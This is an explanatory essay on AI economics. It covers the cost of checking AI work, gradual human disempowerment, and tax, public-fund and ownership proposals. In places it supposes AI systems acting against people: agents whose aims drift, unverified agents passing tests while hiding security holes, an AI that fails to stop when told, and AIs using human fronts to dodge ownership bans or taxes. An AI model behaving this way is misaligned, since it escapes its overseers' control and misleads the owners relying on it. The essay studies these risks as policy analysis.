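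Real supply chains deliver bread despite their length, mainly because buyers reject bad goods. A bakery sends back damp flour, and a household that got $37 of value for $100 would find another shop. This works for faults that buyers can see and that cost them money. Alexander's example of a possible failure is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time signals take to travel between the two markets. Every layer of that business would satisfy its own customer, because the traders would make money. Savers would gain very little, even if faster trading brought prices in the two cities into line a few thousandths of a second sooner.

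### Why firms may stop checking

Checking takes human time, and there is a fixed amount of that. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this limit. In the model, the cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is

checker's wage × time until the quality of the work becomes clear ÷ checker's experience.

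A programmer learns about some mistakes in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. The wait is a burden even if nobody is working, because someone remains responsible for any undiscovered error. An experienced checker can often spot mistakes sooner.

Firms automate a task when a machine does it for less than a person's wage, and they can afford to check the machine's work when checking costs less than they have budgeted for it. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the invented example below, harder tasks also take longer to check, and people can at first afford to check the easier half.

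| | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Automated and checked | Automated, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Compute doubles | 80% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Compute doubles again | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checkers lose a fifth of their experience | 100% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The gap between what machines do and what people can check grows from minus 10 points, when people can check more than machines do, to 60. Two doublings after the start, half of all tasks are in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to do but too expensive to check.

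The last row reflects what Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and firms automate those tasks first. In the simplest form of the model, experience fades at a steady rate and practice renews it. If experience fades by 5% a year and practice halves, the stock of experience eventually halves too, with half of that fall in the first 14 years. As evidence that this has begun, the researchers cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data.

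Firms could use AI to check AI. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 5 jobs out of 100. An independent checker that overlooks one mistake in ten lets through 0.5 per 100 jobs. A checker built on the same model as the agent might overlook eight in ten, because it has the same blind spots, and would let through 4. The firm would have a record of thorough checking but eight times as many hidden mistakes as with the independent checker. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots greatly increase the number of missed mistakes, but they do not measure the increase. It should be smallest where the results of the work are visible quickly.

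People also do not have to check every decision. If a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, a supervisor who looked at all of them in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. The supervisor could instead spend five minutes on each of 96 decisions chosen at random. If 5% of the day's decisions are bad, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 10 of the 10,000 are bad, the sample will miss them all on about nine days out of ten. Limited human time therefore makes rare faults much harder to find than common ones, and a rare fault can still be very expensive.

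### The Hollow Economy and its remedies

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use unchecked agents knowingly, because the firm keeps the saving while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose an accountant prepares a tax return for $50. An agent does it for $1, but a proper check of its work costs $60. One in a hundred of the agent's returns contains an error that does $10,000 of damage, and the firm has to pay only a tenth of that. An unchecked return then costs the firm $1 plus an average of $10 for errors. The firm saves $39 on each return, while other people lose an average of $90.

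In the model, the resources lost in this way are

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share that people check, and τ measures how well the agents' aims match human ones, from 0 to 1. With 100 units of agent work, half of it checked, and τ at 0.9, the loss is 5 units. If agent work grows tenfold while s falls to 0.3 and τ to 0.7, the loss is 210 units, or 21% of all agent work instead of 5%.

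That work uses real chips and electricity and looks like real output. It might be a program that passes every test but contains a security hole, or a tutoring system that pleases students by giving them the answers. Catalini and colleagues call the end state a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while the amount useful to people shrinks. One of their small-scale precedents is Zillow, a property company whose pricing software overvalued houses in 2021. Zillow closed its house-buying business because of the losses, so its owners did correct the error, but only after the company had bought the houses.

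The model gives the satisfaction of AI systems a weight between 0 and 1, which leaves open whether the lost resources are wasted. At 0, everything AI systems consume for themselves is waste, while at 1 they are humanity's successors and their consumption counts as much as anyone's.

Catalini and colleagues propose tools that show experts what agents are doing, simulated practice to replace lost junior work, and agents that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody is watching. They want governments to fund shared records for checking AI work and to make firms liable for the damage it does. The tax example shows why several of these would have to come together. Suppose better tools cut the cost of a check from $60 to $20:

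| | Unchecked agent | Accountant | Checked agent | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $11 | $50 | $61 | Unchecked agent |
| Better tools | $11 | $50 | $21 | Unchecked agent |
| Full liability | $101 | $50 | $61 | Accountant |
| Both | $101 | $50 | $21 | Checked agent |

Full liability works only if a court can trace the damage to the firm and the firm can pay. Both conditions are hardest to meet for errors that surface years later, which are also the most expensive to check for.

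If Catalini and colleagues' model is right, growth needs human checkers, and people keep some bargaining power, but only while customers or courts insist on the checks. They contrast this with Restrepo's model, in which growth eventually needs no human work. Their model doesn't estimate how wide the gap is now or how fast agents' aims drift, so it shows how a Hollow Economy could arise but not how likely one is.

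### Why economies have served people so far

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. The other is that these systems need human work and thought to run. A government needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, so it cannot neglect all of them for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If machines did the work, it would disappear, and people would have to rely on votes and purchases alone to keep these systems serving them.

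The closest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the general argument but doubts that taxes are the main reason governments listen to people. On this view, people have influence largely because governments know they can stop working or rebel.

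Losing influence in one area can make people more likely to lose it in another. A company that replaces its workers with machines has more money to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Looser laws and friendlier opinion then let it replace more workers. People could use the state to protect their place in the economy, but by then they might have less influence over the state.

Because people start with plenty of influence everywhere, the same links could also keep things stable. A small invented model shows that they can do so under light pressure but fail under heavier pressure. Suppose people have a share h of full influence in each of the three systems, and automation removes 2 percentage points of it a year. People win some back, but only by using their influence in the other two systems, so each year they recover 0.1 × h × (1 − h). Influence then settles at about 72%. If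 automation removes 3 points a year, influence falls to zero in about a century, because people can recover at most 2.5 points a year. Near the halfway mark the decline slows to half a point a year, which could easily look like stability, and then it speeds up again. If people could recover 10% of the lost influence each year regardless of their influence in the other systems, influence would settle at 70% even under the heavier pressure.

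Nobody has measured any of these rates. But the model shows that the argument depends on how strong the pressure from automation is compared with how quickly people respond, and that links between the systems can help or harm depending on that balance.

Culture may be the easiest of the three to defend. Machines could produce nearly all videos and articles, but people have limited waking hours, and a small budget would be enough to fill those hours with material that encourages people to keep their say. People would still have to choose it over whatever holds their attention best.

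### Losing power while keeping the title

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared owners with kings in an interview with Wiblin. Kings once owned nearly everything in their countries. They ended up as figureheads who kept their titles and some of their palaces but had little room to act.

The comparison between owners of AI companies and English kings is weaker than it looks, because the kings lost power to other people, who could organise and fight for it. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, and later monarchs gave way knowing this. Owners of AI companies would face no such opponents unless AI systems sought power for themselves, and gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen without that.

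*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes weak influence from permanent disempowerment. People could be numerous and prosperous, and keep their legal authority, yet have almost no effect on where civilisation goes. That becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic way of regaining influence. Managers who have forgotten how to run their company have weak influence over it. If they could not stop its AI agents without bankrupting it, they would be closer to permanent disempowerment.

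The most extreme case is an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming. Autonomous companies might start in finance or logistics and spread to mining, oil drilling and forestry, which supply other industries with raw materials. This would be bleak for most people, but they could survive as long as the companies needed something from them. If the companies formed a closed production loop, they would need nothing from people, who would have no leverage. The companies' waste and use of land might then be dangerous even if no company intended harm. No one would have been responsible for making this economy safe, because it would have arisen without anyone deciding to build it.

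*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while human institutions decay. This assumption is open to question because chip factories and power grids depend on working courts, banks and governments. An economy that wore down those institutions could stall before machines were able to replace them.

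### Buying computing power to keep up with rivals

Some demand for computing power comes from the need to match an opponent. Suppose each of two states wants 20 units for its own purposes plus four fifths of whatever the other has. They settle at 100 units each, since 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100. Each would want only 20 if the other had none, so 80 of the 100 are a response to the rival. If each state instead insisted on having 5% more than the other, only their budgets would limit how much they acquired.

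People want defence, and voters may well approve of the spending. But consumers cannot reduce that spending by buying something else, and the two states would be about as safe from each other with 20 units each. The counts of chip users described earlier do not list armed forces separately, so the size of this demand today is unclear.

Rivalry between states can also push them to hand decisions to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a modern army without AI would be outmatched, so governments would have to rely on automated defence whether or not anyone had tried to seize power from them. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect competition between states to force governments to adopt AI. A general who insisted on approving every response to a drone attack might lose to one who let machines respond automatically.

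Firms face similar pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes companies that first let AI write emails and later let it run departments and supply chains. Once machines set the pace, firms need more of them to keep up, and switching them off would do more harm each year because more people's livelihoods depend on them.

Much of this work could be wasted. Suppose a hospital's agent disputes a refused insurance claim with 20 pages of argument, and the insurer's agent answers with 20. A year later both sides write 2,000 pages, and the hospital wins as often as before. The computing began with a patient who wanted treatment, and people own both companies, but the extra pages do not help the patient. Switching insurers would not help if they all did the same. Competition that improves the product, such as drug companies racing to find a cure, does not have this problem.

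### Whether good AI advisers would keep owners in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats handing decisions to AI as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that if the AI does what people want, handing it decisions could increase their effective control, because people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. Today a nurse with a pension has almost no influence over the companies the pension fund owns. An AI agent acting for the nurse could read every company's reports and vote the shares as the nurse would want.

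The layers of management between an owner and the work already pass on the owner's aims imperfectly. If five layers of human managers each kept 90% of the owner's aim, about 59% would survive, while ten layers of agents that each kept 99% would preserve about 90%. An agent could also report straight to the owner, which would remove most of the layers. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says this would take an AI that acts as a component of its user and has no separate purposes, but admits that the idea is still far from a technical plan.

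This reply is convincing when the owner can tell whether the adviser is faithful. Otherwise the checking problem returns, although one adviser is easier to test than a hundred layers. It also matters whom the adviser follows. If a ministry's AI followed the ministry's rules, the minister might do little more than sign papers. If it followed the minister personally, one person would gain a great deal of power at the expense of parliament and the civil service.

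*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which people working with AI assistants compete against people working alone. The assisted teams will win if they are faster, even when their work reflects human values less well. For example, a newspaper whose reporters let an assistant choose their stories could outsell one whose reporters choose their own. People would still own the newspaper and sign its articles, but its reporters would no longer decide what it covered.

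### Whether competition punishes owners who keep control

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Tyler Cowen asks why the future would not be decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership to boot". He notes that any individual today would be helpless if society united against them, but this hardly ever happens because people do not collude that well. Chinese and American AIs also seem unlikely to collude.

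According to thezvi, this misses the point, because the argument involves no collusion. Each owner separately finds that an AI pursuing a goal on its own does better than one that waits for instructions. Owners who insist on giving instructions lose business to those who don't. Competition among AIs would protect people from a cartel, but on this account it also pushes people out of the decisions.

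The strength of that push depends on what kind of control the owners keep. Suppose two firms start out equal, and one has no human control and grows by 20% a year.

| What the other firm's owners keep | What it costs | Its share of the two firms' capital after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| The profits and the power to stop the AI | 10% of its capital, once | 47% |
| The same, with fresh safety tests for every new model | 1 point of growth a year | 40% |
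| Approval of every major decision | 5 points of growth a year | 11% |

The firm in the first row gives its AI as much day-to-day freedom as the rival's AI has, and its AI pursues profit just as hard. The only difference is that it must hand over the proceeds and stop when told. Competition is a serious threat to owners who want to approve everything, but a mild one to owners who only want to set the purpose. The critics are therefore right that people can hand over day-to-day direction without losing ownership or end use. But this depends on the AI actually stopping when told, and ensuring that for each new model is a recurring cost.

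A commenter under the *Gradual Disempowerment* post asked for one simple story, plausible at every step, that ends with AIs in power instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The hard step to explain is how owners would lose the ability to spend their profits. The reported profits might be false, a state that no longer needed the owners might stop protecting them, or their own AI might persuade them to give the money away. Each of these could happen to some owners, but nobody has shown why it would happen to nearly all of them.

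*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the risk of gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of the risk of an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, but a concentration of power would leave most people unable to direct the machines, and it would take fewer unusual steps than gradual disempowerment.

### Whether people can take decisions back

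*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they appear. A decline over decades would give voters many elections in which to react, time they might not have in a sudden takeover.

In the earlier model, people recover influence fastest when they still have about half of it, and below that every further loss makes recovery slower. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason why governments might wait anyway. They respond to visible collapses, for example with emergency relief when an industry fails, but leave a slow loss of human economic influence alone. The institutions that should correct this are under the same short-term pressure. But governments sometimes act early. Idaho and Utah ruled out legal personhood for AI before any AI had seriously sought it.

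thezvi doubts that governments could enforce a rule requiring human oversight of important decisions. An AI could pay a person to act as its front. An overseer who did not understand the decisions, and who risked being replaced for slowing things down, would approve them all. Firms in countries without the rule would also have an advantage. The rule might work better if, as in the sampling example, overseers examined a few decisions properly instead of signing all of them, though rare faults would still get through.

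Alexander was pessimistic about controlling software that no company runs. If a government banned a ride-hailing company, a programmer could write an app that took payment in bitcoin and paid a bounty to anyone who supplied it with computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running unless they also arrested every driver and passenger. But the app would still need servers, phones and roads, all of which have owners that a government can find. Finding out who owns a data centre or receives its income is much easier than finding out who really made the decisions inside it.

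## Taxes, public funds and ownership rules that could keep computing power tied to people

To influence who owns machines and who benefits from them, governments could tax what people buy, tax the machines, take or distribute company shares, hand out computing power, or forbid AI systems to own anything. A tax that raises plenty of money while machines serve people could raise almost none once machines serve themselves. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that American lawmakers jumped to asking "which tax?" before settling what the tax was for.

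### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines take over most work but people remain the customers. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption in the first stage and capital in the second.

Korinek and Lockwood would spare capital at first because taxing it discourages people from building machines. Suppose someone with $100 can spend it now or invest it for a year at 20%. If a consumption tax takes 20 cents of every dollar they spend, they can buy $80 of goods now or $96 of goods next year, so waiting still earns 20%. If the state instead takes a quarter of investment income, they can buy $100 of goods now or $115 next year, so waiting earns only 15%. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model,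 a government can always replace a tax on the ordinary return to capital with a higher consumption tax that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, unless evasion limits how high the consumption tax can go.

Revenue from wage taxes would shrink as machines took over the work. About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If people work 0.5% less for each 1% cut in take-home pay, then under the paper's formula a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when labour earns 60% of all income, and less than 10% when labour earns a tenth.

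Taxes come to a quarter of American GDP and consumption to two thirds, so a consumption tax that replaced every other tax would have to take about 37.5% of consumer spending. That rate would raise enough only while people consume most of what the economy makes, because a founder who keeps reinvesting a fortune pays nothing. Under the saving rule described earlier, owners who earned 20% would consume about 24% of net output, and the tax would raise 9% of output. If people consumed 1%, it would raise less than 0.4%.

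A tax on the AI services that households buy, such as chatbot subscriptions, is a consumption tax too. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business customers, because taxes on their purchases pile up along a supply chain. If three AI firms in a row each add a 10% tax and pass it on, the final customer pays 33% more.

In May 2026, Representative Greg Casar proposed a tax on tokens to pay for a jobs programme. According to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, Casar argued that the revenue would rise with AI use, even if employers laid people off before AI companies made a profit. But the layoffs would come from business use of AI, which Korinek and Lockwood would leave untaxed.

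### Harvesting an economy that machines own

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital. As in the earlier saving model, one unit of capital becomes A units by the end of the year. The entity spends a share 1 − γ of these on its own goals, where γ is its discount factor. The state cannot tax that spending, and people get nothing from it. The state then takes a share τ of the remaining γA units and gives it to people. The entity keeps the other (1 − τ)γA units as capital for the next year.

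A higher tax gives people more every year but leaves less capital to grow. After t years the state has taken its cut t times, so people's consumption in year t is

c_t = τ · γA · K_0 · [(1 − τ)γA]^t,

where K_0 is the capital at the start. Under logarithmic utility, people's satisfaction that year is

ln τ + t · ln(1 − τ) + terms that do not contain τ.

The state multiplies each year's satisfaction by β^t, where β is the human discount factor, and adds up all the years. Apart from a constant multiplier, the part that depends on the tax is

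ln τ + [β/(1 − β)] · ln(1 − τ).

At β = 0.96 the fraction in brackets is 24. A small tax increase raises the first term at a rate of 1/τ and lowers the second at a rate of 24/(1 − τ). These rates are equal when τ is 1/25, so the best tax rate is 4%. For any β, the best rate is 1 − β.

The AI's productivity A and its discount factor γ appear only in the terms that do not contain τ, so they affect how much people receive but not which rate serves people best. That rate depends only on how patient people are.

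The 4% applies to everything the entity has left at the end of the year, including its original capital, so it is much heavier than a 4% tax on profit. If the entity's capital grows from 100 to 120 before tax, the state takes 4.8 units, or 24% of the increase. If it grows only to 105, the state takes 4.2 units, or 84%.

The best tax rate changes if people are less willing to postpone consumption. Korinek and Lockwood get about 11% with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 0.5 and 20% growth before tax. The table shows what different rates would raise if the entity started with 100 units of capital and grew by 20% a year before tax.

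| Tax rate | Revenue in the first year | Growth of the entity's capital after tax | Revenue 25 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 18.8% | 89 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 15.2% | 165 |
| 10.6% | 12.7 | 7.3% | 74 |
| 20% | 24 | −4% | 9 |

The tax is a poor substitute for owning the capital. Suppose people and the AI are equally patient, with discount factors of 0.96, and A is 1.2. If people own the capital, their consumption grows by 15.2% a year. If the AI owns it and pays the 4% tax, their consumption grows by only 10.6%, because the AI's spending also slows the growth of the capital. After 50 years, people would consume about eight times as much if they owned the capital as they would if they received the tax.

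### Whether the AI would pay

The calculation assumes one country, a state that can measure and collect the tax, and an AI that does not resist. It also assumes that the AI spends the same share on itself whatever the tax rate. A real AI might classify a new data centre as spending on its own goals, and tax inspectors would have to show that it was capital.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) doubts that the tax would mean much in the case it is designed for, and asks why an AI beyond human control would let people tax it. If people are still in control, Weinzierl sees little radical in the proposal, since most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, and some lost investment would hardly matter in a very rich economy. Weinzierl also thinks these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate,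 a benefit that standard tax theory ignores.

Even if this objection is right, an AI could own wealth and still obey the law, as companies do now and as Hanson and Guive expect AIs to do. The harvesting tax could work on such an AI, but it would not work on one strong enough to ignore the courts.

Corporate taxes already apply to owners that are not human, so they could be a starting point. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the ordinary return on capital. An AI company that reinvested nearly all its surplus might report almost no taxable profit. A harvesting tax would have to count everything the company accumulated.

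The state also has to pass the money on. A government could instead keep most of the revenue, as the rentier states described earlier do with their oil money. Weinzierl would rather subsidise many kinds of work, including work that is unpaid today, than pay everyone a basic income.

### Taxing computing power

A compute tax falls on chips or data centres, so it is a tax on capital. Korinek and Lockwood oppose it while people direct the investment, comparing it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They would reserve it for the second stage and apply it only to AI entities.

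Opponents also say it is too early for a compute tax. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* contrasts computing with cigarettes, which governments tax to reduce smoking. Making computing more expensive would also reduce medical research, translation and engineering. The article adds that AI helps some workers and replaces others, and that nobody yet knows enough about a fully automated economy to write its tax code.

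The article gives no estimate of how much a tax would slow AI. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, a 10% tax would delay a buyer by about three months. A tax of that size would neither stop machines from working for other machines nor do the damage its critics fear, although a much higher one could.

American lawmakers are closer to taxing data centres than to taxing AI entities. The *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), released in August by Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, suggests a tax of a few percent on data-centre operators' revenue, mainly to raise money for communities and displaced workers.

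One of its rules against tax avoidance would suit a world in which machines work for other machines, because it would tax computing that serves no customers. A company that uses its own data centre has no outside customers and therefore no receipts to tax. For the largest operators, the staff would calculate minimum receipts from the cost of the buildings, chips, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin. If a data centre sold nothing, its yearly costs were $1.4 billion and the margin was 20%, the company would owe about $50 million, a 3% tax on $1.68 billion.

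Taxing receipts can be harsh on companies with thin margins. If a data centre takes in $100 and makes $5 of profit, a 3% tax on receipts takes 60% of that profit before any other tax. According to the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, total taxes could exceed 100% of profits in some parts of the country. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that tax specialists from across the political spectrum think the tax code should treat industries alike.

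Senator Ron Wyden has since turned the white paper into a draft bill and will chair the Finance Committee from 2027. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10% tax on data-centre revenue. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) says Congress is unlikely to pass a separate data-centre tax but could add one to a larger bill.

Ending existing tax breaks is more likely, because some Republicans support that too. Senator Mark Warner's proposal to stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment at once would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

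### Moving to where taxes are lower

Companies can build their next data centre elsewhere, so American states have competed for them with tax breaks. Virginia's costs the state about $1.6 billion a year. When the state Senate voted in early 2026 to end it, an industry group warned that this would "effectively halt investment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Officials Debate Whether It's Time to Scrap Tax Breaks* (2026). In June the Senate proposed a fee that would raise $582 million in its first year, while the House plan kept the tax break and added no fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*.

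A company's threat to leave matters less where voters don't want data centres. Akin cites a count showing that voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures. The threat is more serious when companies could move to another country. Representative Ted Lieu, who may lead a new House committee on AI, has warned that blocking construction at home would push it abroad. In November President Trump threatened American companies that build AI data centres in other countries with "a tremendous tax", according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), but gave no details.

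A country that taxes AI capital can end up with a shrinking share of it even if no company moves. Suppose two countries start with equal AI capital, each earning 20%, and only one collects the 4% harvesting tax. After 50 years the taxing country has less than 12% of the combined capital, though its people have received a growing income all that time. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to coordinate their taxes.

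A tax on sales to a country's own residents is much harder to escape. The Senate staff would tax services that data centres in space sell to American customers, and would collect the money from the customers' payments if necessary. But an orbiting data centre that needed no human customers could avoid the tax by selling only to other machines, like the orphaned research divisions that Moravec imagined on asteroids.

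Land, radio spectrum and mineral deposits cannot move either. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing the income from them heavily, because the tax does not reduce their supply. In the earlier example of machines competing for land, people received 2.5 units of output because they owned the land. If machines held the land but the state taxed all the income from it, the machines would again stop multiplying at 25, and the state would collect 2.5 units for people. This works as long as the machines need something inside the state's borders.

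### Shares for workers and citizens

Governments could also try to keep ownership of the machines spread among people. The economist Richard Freeman argues that how robots affect incomes depends on who owns them. A worker replaced by a robot gains if they own it and loses if their employer does.

Some workers already own part of the companies they work for. *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (Freeman, 2018) reports that 15.5 million Americans worked for companies with employee stock plans in 2015 and that employees owned about a fifth of those companies. Studies find that such companies are slightly more productive. In surveys, 2.3% of workers who owned shares in their employer had been laid off, compared with 9.9% of those who did not. But the median holding was only $10,000, and Freeman estimates that spreading profit-sharing and stock ownership more widely might add about 5%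 to the median income.

Employee ownership also has little to do with AI chips. A company with no employees has no employee-owners, and a cook who owns part of a restaurant chain gains nothing when AI replaces the accountants at another company.

Pension funds own a much wider range of companies. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that American workers would own at least half of all corporate equity by 1985, mostly through their pensions. Their share stopped growing at a little over 35%. Sweden made workers put an extra 2.5% of their pay into private investment funds. But people can use this money only when they retire, and contributions based on pay shrink when wages fall.

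James Albus's trusts, which Moravec supported, would give every citizen shares whether or not they had a job. Korinek and Lockwood discuss a similar idea called Universal Basic Capital. If people could sell their shares, and 3% of the remaining holders sold everything each year, half the population would have none after 23 years. If wages were negligible by then, these people would have little chance of buying back in. Banning people from selling or borrowing against their shares would prevent this, but they could not then use the shares to pay for an emergency.

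### Public funds

A state can also own shares on behalf of all its residents. Alaska invests part of its oil income in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. The fund had grown to $91.9 billion by October 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026).

The table shows how much various funds hold, or would hold, for each person, and what they could pay out at 5% a year. The calculations use populations of 340 million for the United States and 69 million for Britain.

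| Fund | Total value | Value per person | 5% of that, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2017 | $1.03 trillion | $193,000 | $9,650 |
| Alaska, 2026, per dividend recipient | $91.9 billion | $153,000 | $7,650 |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $176 | $9 |
| Britain's AI venture fund, 2026 | $675 million | $10 | 50 cents |

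Alaskans receive far less than 5% of the fund. Nearly 600,000 of them got a $1,000 dividend in 2026, plus $200 to help with energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The dividends come to about $600 million, less than 1% of the fund. The fund's annual report shows $3.8 billion going to the state government, which relies on the fund for about two thirds of its unrestricted revenue.

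Public ownership has lasted in Alaska, but politicians decide how much of the income residents can spend themselves. The legislature sets the dividend. Residents each received $331 in 1984 and $3,269 in 2008, though the 2008 amount included a one-time rebate. In 2016 the governor vetoed half of the money legislators had approved for the dividend.

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. Companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI and related businesses would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or about $1,000 per person. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is wrong, because the $1,000 would be paid yearly. Monthly payments of that size would use up more than half of the fund every year.

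The fund would also vote its shares and appoint company directors, so the state would gain both a large say in what the machines do and a claim on their income. According to Reason, the state would also take half of any new shares, which would protect the public from the dilution that weakened the old landowners. But OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell about 5% of its shares every year, and its stake would fall from a half to a quarter in 13 or 14 years.

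Paying every American $50,000 a year at the same 5% would require a $340 trillion fund, almost fifty times Sanders's estimate. A public fund could replace wages only if AI companies became far more valuable than they are now. That is also when people would need the money most, which is why Korinek and Lockwood see such funds as insurance.

The bill had almost no chance of passing when Sanders introduced it, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* (2026). Critics point out that Norway's fund limits itself to 10% of any one company. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills.

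Trump prefers voluntary stakes. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 and could reportedly donate shares to start it, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. By July the White House had published no details.

The U.S. government already has about $27 billion in corporate stakes. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that it manages them without the special inspector and congressional panel that oversaw its shares after the 2008 financial crisis. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that stakes in AI companies would give the government a financial reason to help those companies grow. If machines began working mainly for other machines and this raised the value of AI companies, a government that depended on their shares might be slow to object.

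### Giving people computing power

A government could give people computing power directly and let each person decide how to use their share. Dividing the mid-2026 stock of 31 million H100-equivalents equally among eight billion people would give each person about 34 hours a year on one H100, worth about $100 at $3 an hour. Giving away only a tenth would provide about 3.4 hours each and leave the rest for other users. That tenth would be 3.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

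The grant would have to be a percentage of total capacity, because if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a fixed grant of 34 hours would be less than 1% of an equal share after five years. A percentage would also protect people against losing their jobs to AI. If an H100 could do the work of a software engineer and rented for $250,000 a year, an equal share of today's stock would be worth about $970 a year instead of $100.

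Most people would probably sell their hours to a company that could use them in bulk. The buyer would then decide how the chips were used, and the grant would work like a cash payment that rose and fell with the price of computing. Banning sales would keep those decisions with the recipients, but someone who needed five hours would leave the other 29 unused. The American tax and fund proposals described above would all pay out money or public services.

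### Keeping AI systems from owning anything

Governments could bar AI systems from owning anything, as Ohio's bill would, instead of taxing what they own. The choice between a ban and a tax matters most if AI-run holdings have a higher saving rate than people do. In the earlier example, AI-run holdings with a discount factor of 0.99 grew about 3.1% a year relative to those of human owners with a factor of 0.96. A yearly tax of 3% on AI-run holdings alone would cancel that gain. Korinek and Lockwood's 4% tax would shrink those holdings by 1% a year relative to human ones. A tax on all capital would leave the AI's advantage in place, unless people saved the money they received from the tax.

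A small tax can therefore do much of what a ban would do. It would also still let AIs own property, which Guive, Salib and Goldstein think would give AIs something to lose in a conflict with people. A ban would work better where the state cannot measure what an AI has accumulated, since a court would only have to decide who the legal owner was.

Both rules would tempt people to act as fronts for AIs. A person could register a company in their own name and let an AI decide what to do with the profits. Under a ban, that person would be the legal owner and could take the money at any time, so the AI could never be sure of keeping it. Under a tax, the same arrangement would help the AI pass as a human owner and avoid paying.

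A ban would not affect human owners who already have everything they want and reinvest the rest. Korinek and Lockwood's AI entity can also serve as a model of these owners, because it makes little difference to everyone else whether the capital belongs to an AI or to a few people who consume hardly any of its output. A consumption tax would raise little from these owners, but a harvesting tax on their companies would raise as much as it would from an AI.
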